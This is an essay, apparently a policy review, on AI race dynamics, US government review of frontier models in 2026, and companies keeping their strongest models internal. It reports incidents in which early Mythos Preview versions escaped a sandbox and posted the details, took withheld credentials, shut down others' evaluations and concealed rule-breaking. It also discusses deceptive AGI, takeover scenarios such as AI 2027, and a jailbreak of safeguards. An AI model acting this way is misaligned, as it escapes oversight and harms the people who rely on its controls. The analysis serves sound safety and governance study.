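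The leading state's intentions can also change. Suppose the rival rates the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm of war still at 10. It should then hold back from war only if it thinks the chance of domination is no more than 10%. The rival would find it hard to be that confident about American intentions, because the United States elects a president every four years.

Patell and Guest are more optimistic about realistic cases, in which the rival is unsure about nearly everything. If Chinese leaders saw a 50% chance that a decisive advantage was possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 30% chance that it would then use it against them, they would face an overall risk of 7.5%. That is below the 10% limit, and even modest reassurance could keep it there. This is a good argument for trying to reassure them, although nobody knows what Chinese leaders believe.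 The United States has so far mostly sent the opposite signal. Its official plan refers to "global dominance", and its president proclaims that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

A leader can inform a rival of its pledges and laws by publishing them, but limits built into AI systems require much more openness. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how American models should behave. A rival would have to check that the models followed those documents, that nobody had since retrained them, and that there were no secret models without the limits. The same applies to their more speculative idea of weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A leader that hides its methods to protect its lead can't easily allow such checks. Publishing results is no substitute, because a mathematical proof produced by an American model shows China how capable the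 model is, but not what the American government intends to do with it.

Reassurance can also backfire. Patell and Guest want Congress to have more oversight of secret programmes for AI-derived weapons, but they warn that new rules for such weapons could make rivals think the weapons are coming.

For the leading state, sharing safety research is a smaller concession. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares it to the American decision to share information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Tegmark's argument for publishing safety methods applies to countries as well as companies. Sharing makes everyone safer, but it doesn't reveal much about the leading state's intentions, because an aggressive state has as much reason to share as a restrained one.

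### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Katzke and Futerman think countries can avoid the race, because each would rather both held back than race alone. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each country would do better by racing whether or not the other held back, so both would race.

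With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will too. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be more than 50%. If racing alone were worth more than 10, as Aschenbrenner presumably believes, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's claim that imperfect checks would be enough therefore depends on how bad they think winning would be.

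Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when a pause is in a country's own interest. (Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. A third, Leonard Dung, also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* and the paper on the triple risk.)

In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser benefits as much as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A catastrophe, which subtracts *C* from both countries' payoffs, has a 15% chance of happening if the winner raced and no chance if the winner paused. A country that pauses can still win, so a pause is closer to slow and careful development than to a permanent ban.

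For two equally capable countries, with fairly little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the paper's formulas give these minimum values of *C*:

| Winner's advantage | Risk if the winner raced | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

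In the first row, if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both countries race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Halving the winner's advantage makes a pause much easier, so people who doubt that superintelligence would be decisive in war have less reason to race.

The 15% risk figure is a weak point in the model. Roussel and colleagues derive it from surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those answers concern AI in general, but the figure should measure the extra risk from racing. It also determines how much speed a country gains by racing, which is why a risk of 30% makes it harder to pause alone. If racing brought the same speed at a 5% risk, the 1.6 in the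 first row would rise to 6.8.

The result also requires governments to think that losing control of AI is worse than losing to a rival. A government that considers them equally bad has a *C* of 0 when the winner takes everything, and it races. Katzke and Futerman assume governments of roughly this kind but reach a different conclusion because they also count the dangers of war and a domestic power grab, which Roussel and colleagues leave out. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation when they are added to a model of the race.

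A lead can make a mutual pause harder to reach. Suppose that *C* is 2 and the winner takes everything. Two equal countries can then both pause if they trust each other. If one of them instead has a lead slightly larger than the advantage a country gains by racing (0.2 against 0.15 in the model's units), the leader will pause whatever its rival does, as supporters of a lead hope. But the rival will pause only if *C* is at least 3.6, so it races to catch up and has about a 38% chance of winning. The risk of catastrophe is then nearly 6%, which is lower than the 15% if two equal countries race but higher than the zero if they both pause.

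## One government project or several companies

The American lead in AI belongs to several competing companies, although game theorists usually treat each country as a single player. A government that wants to keep the lead can leave development to those companies, direct their work, or merge it into one national project.

| | Competing companies | Companies under state direction | One government project |
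|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Each company decides what to announce, and needs customers and staff | Officials can also withhold rules and test results | Officials decide what anyone outside learns |
| Security | Differs from company to company | Government can set standards and help meet them | Best protection, but the most tempting target |
| Pace | Rivalry at home pushes everyone to hurry | Reviews may delay releases, but the rivalry continues | Pooled chips speed up the work; bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas slow it down |
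| Who decides | Several chief executives and boards | The same people and a few officials | One chain of command under the president |

In 2026 the United States moved from competing companies towards state direction, mostly out of public view.

### From a forecast to the Genesis Mission

*IV. The Project*, in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), is mainly a forecast that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects that once AI does something frightening enough, Washington will react as it did to Covid in March 2020, when Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks. The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The army wouldn't necessarily employ them, and the arrangement might look more like the Pentagon's contracts with Boeing, or a joint venture between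 the government, the AI companies and the owners of the data centres.

He also thinks such a project would be the least bad option. In his view, no private company can protect its weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service, and no chief executive should command what may become the most powerful weapon in the world. Western companies would also have to coordinate before they could use a lead to work on safety, and merging them would achieve that. But he isn't confident that the government would run the project well. After Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort didn't begin until December 1941.

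The *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024 by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had the approval of all 12 commissioners. Its top recommendation was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report proposed long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence rating that would give AI supplies national priority. These measures are milder than the single secret laboratory that the comparison suggests, and neither requires the companies to merge.

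*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory, but also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. If it is right about the spies, merging the laboratories would bring some of them into the project unless vetting caught them first.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. The mission is much narrower than Aschenbrenner's project. The Department of Energy is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research, while the frontier companies remain separate competitors.

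### Government review of unreleased models

Companies have submitted models for government testing since the Biden administration. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, made voluntary agreements with developers and focused mainly on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the participants.

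The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, gives the central role to an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency. Its director decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order rules out compulsory licences. The benchmark for covered models measures only hacking, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would apparently not qualify.

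Under the order, the benchmark and the threshold for coverage are classified, but the framework itself, which is meant to cover matters such as confidentiality and the choice of partners, is not. Policymakers had expected to see details, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported, but officials kept the framework private when they finished it in August. One official explained that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

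Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement. The public doesn't know which models it covers or who the trusted partners are. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director wouldn't name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

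Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that a detailed hacking benchmark could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. But that risk doesn't justify hiding the procedure for choosing partners. If the procedure is secret, small developers can't tell whether officials treat them the same way as large ones. They have some reason to worry. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

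### The order on Claude Fable 5

The government showed that it could stop a model without licences. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order ruled them out, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone who wasn't a US national. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

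Officials were worried about a jailbreak that might let people use Fable 5 to find software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government hadn't given it a detailed written justification. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of American export controls of this kind. The government hasn't published the order, so outside lawyers have had to rely largely on Anthropic's description, as *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* does in Just Security.

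Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had released a successor, Fable 5.1, by early September. Still, the episode makes the review framework look less voluntary, because a company that refuses a review now has to consider that the government might shut off its best model overnight with an order that isn't public.

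### The Super Intelligence Force

In August members of Congress criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Two months later the president announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

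The Super Intelligence Force is supposed to implement the safety accord that six companies signed in September. Jay Clayton may let the industry write its own safety and security standards through a self-regulatory body, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The force began work in mid-October with a 120-day timetable and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The president promised that it would also consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

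CAISI, the civilian testing centre, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that its officials were informally reporting to a White House office. That arrangement makes the centre easier to pressure, whether it is testing a Chinese model or one from an American company that has displeased the president.

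Aschenbrenner's government project could still happen by 2028, as he forecast, but this is far from it, since the companies still own their models and compete with each other. A small group of officials does now have a say in when the public gets the most powerful models, and outsiders can't see the rules those officials apply.

### What one project would gain and lose

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought compares one Western project with several. It calls the answer very unclear, but its best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power.

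The first benefit of a merger is that American companies would no longer have to race each other. Forethought thinks this would matter less than it seems, because teams within the project might still compete and good regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also make companies safer, for example by giving them reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research. Forethought admits that it may be too hopeful about regulation, and the one-page accord of September 2026 suggests that it was too hopeful.

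The second benefit is security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the best protection the government has. But some of the security risk grows with the number of people and buildings, so a very large project could have more weak points than several small ones. Rivals would also attack it earlier and harder. Forethought therefore expects centralisation to protect model weights better against terrorists and minor states than against China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal them. Forethought also sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies.

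Forethought weighs these benefits against the danger of a coup. A few people in charge of the only frontier project could train its systems to be secretly loyal to them, and fewer independent experts would be able to find out. Competing companies must sell their best models to keep up with each other, but a monopoly could keep its best systems to itself and leave everyone else with much weaker ones. The project would also be closer to the president than any one of several companies would be.

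Aschenbrenner argues that countries control nuclear weapons through courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders, not by letting many companies have their own arsenals. These safeguards have lasted much longer than any AI company's governance scheme. But as Amodei warns, powerful AI could make those officers unnecessary, so the history of nuclear weapons is less reassuring than Aschenbrenner suggests.

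Careful design could reduce the danger. Forethought describes a project that would do only the basic training and safety testing, then share models close to the frontier with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The project would have limited legal powers and would be open about capabilities and risks. However, a government may suffer no consequences if it stops following its own rules, unlike a company that stops competing, which goes out of business. Forethought hasn't seen a plan with strong enough checks.

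It also rejects the claim that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the revenue and both profit. Governments can also get heavily involved through contracts and partnerships. Events so far fit this view, since Washington became much more involved in 2026 without merging any companies.

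### Would China speed up too?

The effect on China is the hardest part of Forethought's argument to judge. If the United States pooled its chips, it could build a longer lead and then slow down without falling behind. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, trying harder to steal the model weights, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of new chips. Pausing might also be politically difficult for American leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China.

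Suppose the United States has seven times as much compute as China, as Dan Wang estimates, and each country's compute is split equally among four companies. Each American company then has seven times as much as each Chinese one. If only the United States pools its chips, the ratio rises to 28 to one. If China does the same, the ratio returns to seven to one, but both projects now move faster, so the American lead would be shorter in months. An eight-month lead would become four months if both countries doubled their speed.

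A merger could still make the leader safer under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, in which the leader's safety level is its margin over the second team divided by that team's enmity. Suppose the best American company is 0.05 ahead of the next American one and 0.3 ahead of the best Chinese one, and all its rivals have an enmity of 0.5. Its safety level is then only 0.1. After a merger the nearest rival is Chinese, so the level rises to 0.6. If the merger frightens Beijing enough to double its enmity to 1, the level is 0.3, still three times the level before the merger. The gain disappears only if China also reduces the gap to 0.1.

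These numbers are invented, and the people running a project built to win might not want to be careful. But judging by the numbers, China would probably have to react very strongly to cancel out the benefit of ending the race at home.

So far, there is little sign that China is speeding up its AI work in response to the US. It gave AGI little attention in its five-year plan, even after the commission's call for a Manhattan Project and the launch of the Genesis Mission. A real merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under military guard would alarm China much more than either, although its chip shortage would limit how much it could speed up. China's possible reaction weakens the case for a single project, but concentration of power is a better reason to oppose one.

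### What Congress, courts and allies would see

A classified project could still make its main developments public. It could announce that its model had proved a famous theorem, or explain what its best systems can do and why it considers them safe, while keeping the methods and weights secret. But it would have less reason to publicize its work than a company, which has to attract customers and employees. Officials might publish the successes that made the country look strong and keep quiet about the failures, with no competitor able to contradict them.

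Congress, and even the vice president, didn't know about the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner thinks the government shouldn't repeat this with an AI project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He expects the project to cost trillions of dollars, which would also give Congress some power over it. Congress's experience with the review framework is discouraging, though. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were still pressing the White House for information in October, two months after officials had finished the framework.

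A lawsuit has achieved slightly more. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the government's AI evaluation framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. It received 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they revealed very little. The administration later refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The act exempts properly classified information, so a lawsuit over a classified project would probably achieve even less. The June executive order also creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

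Allies would depend on what Washington chose to share. They were waiting for the review framework in August like everyone else, and the Fable 5 order applied to British and Japanese users as much as to Chinese ones. Aschenbrenner wants a closer alliance, modelled on the secret Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it without each other's consent. That veto would be an outside check on an American project, but the public in the allied countries might know nothing about it.

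Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which Forethought describes as unfinished and doesn't plan to continue, considers a project that several governments would develop together. More governments could object if someone tried to misuse such a project, but more people could also leak its secrets.

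## What happens when the strongest systems are kept inside companies

Even without a secret government project, companies can have AI systems that the public can't use. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the models a company uses itself and those it offers to everyone else. Some gap is unavoidable. Developers save and test versions of a model during training, and once a version is good enough, employees start using it, often to write code and run experiments for the next model. Meanwhile, the company finishes training and builds safeguards against misuse. It can then release the model to everyone, give it to selected customers, or keep it for internal use.

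*The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all spend months inside their companies before release. Safety testing takes up some of that time, but companies also have a commercial reason to wait. A model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its maker if competitors don't have it, and this matters more as models get better at research. However, competition for customers gives companies a reason to release sooner.

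### Three models the public had to wait for

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Willison quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei's announcement that three former medallists had graded the proofs and given them 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*, only about 10% of the human contestants won gold. Wei added that OpenAI didn't plan to release anything as good at mathematics for several months. The company launched GPT-5 a few weeks later but kept the experimental model, which was better at mathematics, internal.

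Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case because Anthropic published a system card for it, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. This was the company's first system card for a model it wasn't releasing to the public. Early signs in training had worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting employees use it widely.

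| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's employees start using an early version |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives it to selected partners under the name Project Glasswing |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, to the public, and Mythos 5 to the partners |
| 12 June | The US government's order leads Anthropic to switch off both |
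| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 6 October | Anthropic moves the partners into a programme with three levels of access |

The public therefore waited six weeks for the model's official announcement and another nine to use anything like it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of free use and withheld the model from everyone else. Its safety policy didn't require it to withhold the model, but it did so because the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

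The release of Fable 5 didn't completely close the gap. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5. These are separate AI systems that spot risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. The public could use the new model for most work, but not for hacking or most biology.

The government issued its order three days later, after a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find software flaws despite the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that even Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest, could write the report's one demonstration of an attack. This is only Anthropic's account, but if it is right, the order kept Fable 5 from its users for almost three weeks and did little to hinder attackers.

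OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 26 June it gave the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and expected to release it in stages, but not to need approval for each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the arrangement a short-term step that shouldn't become the "long-term default", since it kept the best tools from users and from people who defend computer networks.

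OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after further government tests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official denied OpenAI had needed anyone's permission. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI would have found the request hard to refuse after the Fable 5 order.

### What can go wrong before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, points out that a powerful model can do harm before it is released. Someone could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. A test just before release, after months of internal use, comes too late for all of these. Many safety policies still treat public release as the dangerous moment, an approach that is sensible for cars and toys, which mostly endanger the people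 who buy them.

Mythos Preview provides evidence for the third danger. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a locked-down computer and send the researcher a message. It did both and then, without being asked, posted details of the escape on several obscure public websites. In ordinary work, early versions published an employee's code against the employee's wishes, shut down other researchers' evaluations, and took passwords and keys that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them. In rare cases, they broke a rule and then tried to hide that they had broken it.

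Anthropic concluded that early versions of Mythos Preview were using reckless means to finish the tasks people had given them, and it doesn't think the model had hidden goals. It calls Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far, but says it probably also poses the greatest risk from misbehaviour, because people give more capable models harder tasks and less supervision.

Anthropic admits that it didn't know how risky the early versions were when it first let employees use them. Its automated tests couldn't reproduce long working sessions on networked computers, where the incidents occurred. METR had asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. The 24-hour review partly did this, but it evidently missed a lot. None of the incidents did great damage, but delaying the public release by another year wouldn't have prevented any of them.

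Theft also becomes more attractive when the best models are internal. AI Frontiers notes that a country that wants to match the frontier, rather than follow months behind, has to steal a model before its release. Security has been uneven. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Google said its protection of Gemini 2.5 met the second of RAND's five security levels, the fifth of which is meant to stop the world's most capable attackers. If the American lead is larger in internal models than in public ones, a single theft could erase the difference, which outsiders cannot measure.

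### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo's essay for AI Futures is about a later stage, when the model inside the company is AGI. He guessed in 2025 that a new frontier ability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expects companies to keep AGI secret for longer, because their leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a shutdown. He also expects secrecy to be easier, because a company whose AI does most of the research needs to tell fewer people.

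The first problem is that few people would judge whether the system was safe. The few dozen employees studying it would report to a similarly small group of executives and government officials, who would decide which worries to dismiss. This group would have to settle questions such as whether the system should always obey, and whose side it should take if the company and the government disagreed. Officials would hesitate to bring in outside experts, because each one might leak information. Kokotajlo compares this to the physicists of the Manhattan Project, who worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, did some calculations and decided that it wouldn't. He expects similar arguments about AGI to rely less on calculation and more on speculation.

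The people in that group would also have reasons to believe that the system was safe. They would have approved the training methods and wouldn't want to discover that they had taken an enormous risk. A safer design might take months longer and produce a weaker system. The system would probably have behaved well so far, which could reassure them, but a deceptive system would behave well too. Kokotajlo distinguishes ordinary faults, which developers can correct as they go along, from faults that lead a system to stop people from noticing and repairing them. In a system more capable than its developers, one fault of the second kind could be catastrophic. He thinks the most likely outcome is a superhuman system with the wrong goals, whose makers are convinced that it has the goals they intended.

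If the makers were right, the same few people could have the system help them take over the government. Or they might start smaller, by asking it how to avoid being put on trial for risks they had taken earlier. Kokotajlo doesn't think the president would be much of a check. Even leaders with bad intentions would want to tell the White House early, because a president who already knows about the project will probably see a whistleblower as a traitor.

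The companies have so far been less secretive than he predicted. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its employees started using it and described the model's failures in embarrassing detail. It also let government bodies and other outside groups test the model, so more than a few dozen people could look for problems, though the outside testers had no vote on what Anthropic did next. However, Mythos Preview wasn't AGI, and a company has less reason to hide a model that it wants important customers to use. His prediction about government looks more accurate, since officials negotiated with companies over unreleased models throughout 2026 and did not publish the rules.

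### Why he changed his mind about openness

Kokotajlo used to think that if AI development were open, whoever cut the most corners or used AGI most aggressively would win. He no longer expects secrecy to hold rivals back, and he believes only an international agreement could slow the race much.

He had also thought of openness as a single scale, from secrecy to published code and weights. He now thinks the public can know what a system can do, and scientists can study it and criticise the case for its safety, without terrorists getting the weights. He had also underestimated the danger of concentrated power. For both reasons, he came to think that openness does less harm and more good than he had believed.

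His proposals in the AI Futures essay start with a promise. The heads of AI companies would say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and that they won't do it. Companies would then commit themselves to rules that make secrecy difficult, ideally with laws behind them:

1. Once its models reach certain scores, a company keeps a public leaderboard of its best internal results on every important ability.
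2. At least ten thousand outside researchers get monitored access to every model the company is still using internally, to look for faults and to do alignment research.
3. The company publishes a safety case, keeps it up to date and invites comments. Employees may criticise it in public without asking anyone first.

Kokotajlo estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the safety case and looking for signs of misalignment. The same few people would still make the decisions, but they would hear from a much wider range of critics, and a secret takeover would be harder. He accepts that some bad actors would learn some things sooner, and he says he isn't confident in these particular policies.

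The leaderboard looks like the best value of the three proposals. It would cost a company almost nothing to produce, and it would let outsiders see how large the gap was between internal and public models. Giving ten thousand researchers access would be more useful for finding faults but also riskier, because some of them might misuse the model or collect its answers for a competitor. However, a company could watch ten thousand selected people much more closely than it watches millions of customers. The promise by chief executives is the least useful on its own because companies can abandon such promises, as Anthropic did when it dropped its 2023 pledge to stop training under certain conditions.

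### Delaying release alone

Most of the examples from 2026 involved delaying a release while development continued. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*, written that summer, warns that this could increase the risk of an AI system taking over, either for itself or for a small group of people.

It describes two steps to such a takeover. A company first uses an AI system internally to build a more capable successor. The company then releases the successor, which takes over if it has the ability and the motive. Although the takeover happens after release, intervening at that point may be too late, because the first system already shaped the successor's goals during the research. If the first system had the wrong goals or was loyal to a few people, the same is probably true of the successor, which may by then be too capable for anyone to stop.

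The organisation illustrates this with its fictional scenario, *AI 2027*. In late 2027 a system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research and builds Agent-5, which has goals its makers didn't intend. By December the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants doesn't kill off humanity until 2030, but a check at that point would come more than two years too late.

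Delaying release does nothing about the first step and widens the gap between the company's best model and the public's. Suppose a company finishes a better model every three months and releases each one a month later. If a new rule delays every release by another three months, the company still finishes its models on time, but the public has a model one generation older than it would have had. Politicians and the public then know less about what is coming, outside safety researchers have to study older systems, and the company has a larger advantage over everyone else. According to the AI Futures Project, giving the model to selected partners, as Anthropic did, recovers only some of what is lost.

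The post therefore recommends delaying release only if the company also slows development and internal use. It would have companies release models that can do nearly all AI research themselves to the public before using them for research, which reverses the usual order. It raises the same concern about several laws. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model. A company can postpone such a duty by keeping the model internal for longer.

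The post gives four reasons why a company policy of releasing nothing until it is really safe probably wouldn't work against a system capable of taking over. The system might pretend to be safe, or it might outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back. It would be so useful that a company in a race would want to release it anyway. And it might escape, or someone might steal it.

The post treats two objections as more serious: misuse and the help a released model gives other developers. It accepts that once models can help people cause a catastrophe, delaying release reduces misuse in the short term. It describes the effect over the next one to five years as unclear, because release also shows people the dangers and gives the model to many more defenders. In the long term, it predicts that delay will do harm. The balance also depends on the type of danger. Attackers probably have a bigger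 advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, but a company can also block biological requests with less harm to defenders.

A company could deliberately keep publicly available models far behind its own, so that defenders always had better tools than attackers. The post describes this as possibly the best policy against misuse, but a fragile one. It would be very expensive, and if a much more capable model suddenly came out, society would be less prepared than after a series of smaller releases.

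According to the post, perhaps the biggest drawback of releasing a model is that it helps other developers. Competitors can use the model for their own research or train on its answers, so AI advances faster everywhere and the leader's advantage shrinks. A company could try to block such uses, as Anthropic has begun to do. The author guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this drawback. Someone who thinks a long national lead is essential for safety will disagree, since each release gives up some of that lead. But if the strongest models aren't released, the lead consists of a few companies having systems nobody else can examine.

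The post acknowledges its uncertainty and accepts that a delay might be a useful first step towards slowing development as well. Its main argument is strong where AI systems build their successors, but weaker for hacking, because a model becomes much more dangerous once criminals can use it. The post nevertheless says that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it, since the model posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe. But a wave of cyberattacks could do a lot of damage without being a global catastrophe.

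### A head start for defenders

The best argument for holding a model back is that it gives people time to prepare. AI Frontiers calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and suggests that security firms use it to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same tools. Project Glasswing is the first large test of the idea.

The clearest success with Claude Mythos Preview is in Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April, according to its article *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mythos Preview found 271 of these for a single release, Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. One bug Mozilla described was 20 years old. Mozilla released all of these fixes more than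 a month before Fable 5 became available to the public.

The jump in April reflects both the better model and improvements Mozilla made at the same time to its bug-finding system, in which AI models write and run tests to prove that a suspected bug is real. Mozilla had already found many serious bugs with this system using Claude Opus 4.6, which was publicly available. More than 100 people also wrote or reviewed code for the repairs. A high rating doesn't mean that an attacker could have used a bug to take over someone's computer, because Firefox has several layers of defence and an attacker usually needs to combine several bugs.

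Most software projects don't have a staff like Mozilla's. Volunteers maintain many of the open-source programs that companies and governments rely on. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and in the May update to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said it had reported about 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. It was still early, since the usual deadline for repairs is 90 days.

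The numbers were not much better in the autumn. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed nearly 38,000 suspected flaws found by all its models on a public dashboard. It had reported 5,087 of them, and maintainers had repaired 629, or about 12% of those reported. The true number of repairs may be higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone. But finding flaws has clearly become much faster than fixing them.

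Outsiders have had trouble checking these figures. In June, the security expert Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that something about the data was "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since a description of an unrepaired flaw could help attackers. It instead publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding, so people can later check that it hasn't changed the record.

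Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the records about five months after the project began. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs, but its detailed list included only 202. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. (Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws.) These discrepancies make the project's success harder to measure, but they don't affect Mozilla's figures, which come from Mozilla's own records.

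Defenders can also repair many flaws with publicly available models. Anthropic's May update reports that business customers used one, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were faster than the open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code. This supports the AI Futures Project's point that a wide release puts more defenders to work, although it doesn't show how many attackers would have benefited if Mythos Preview itself had been released.

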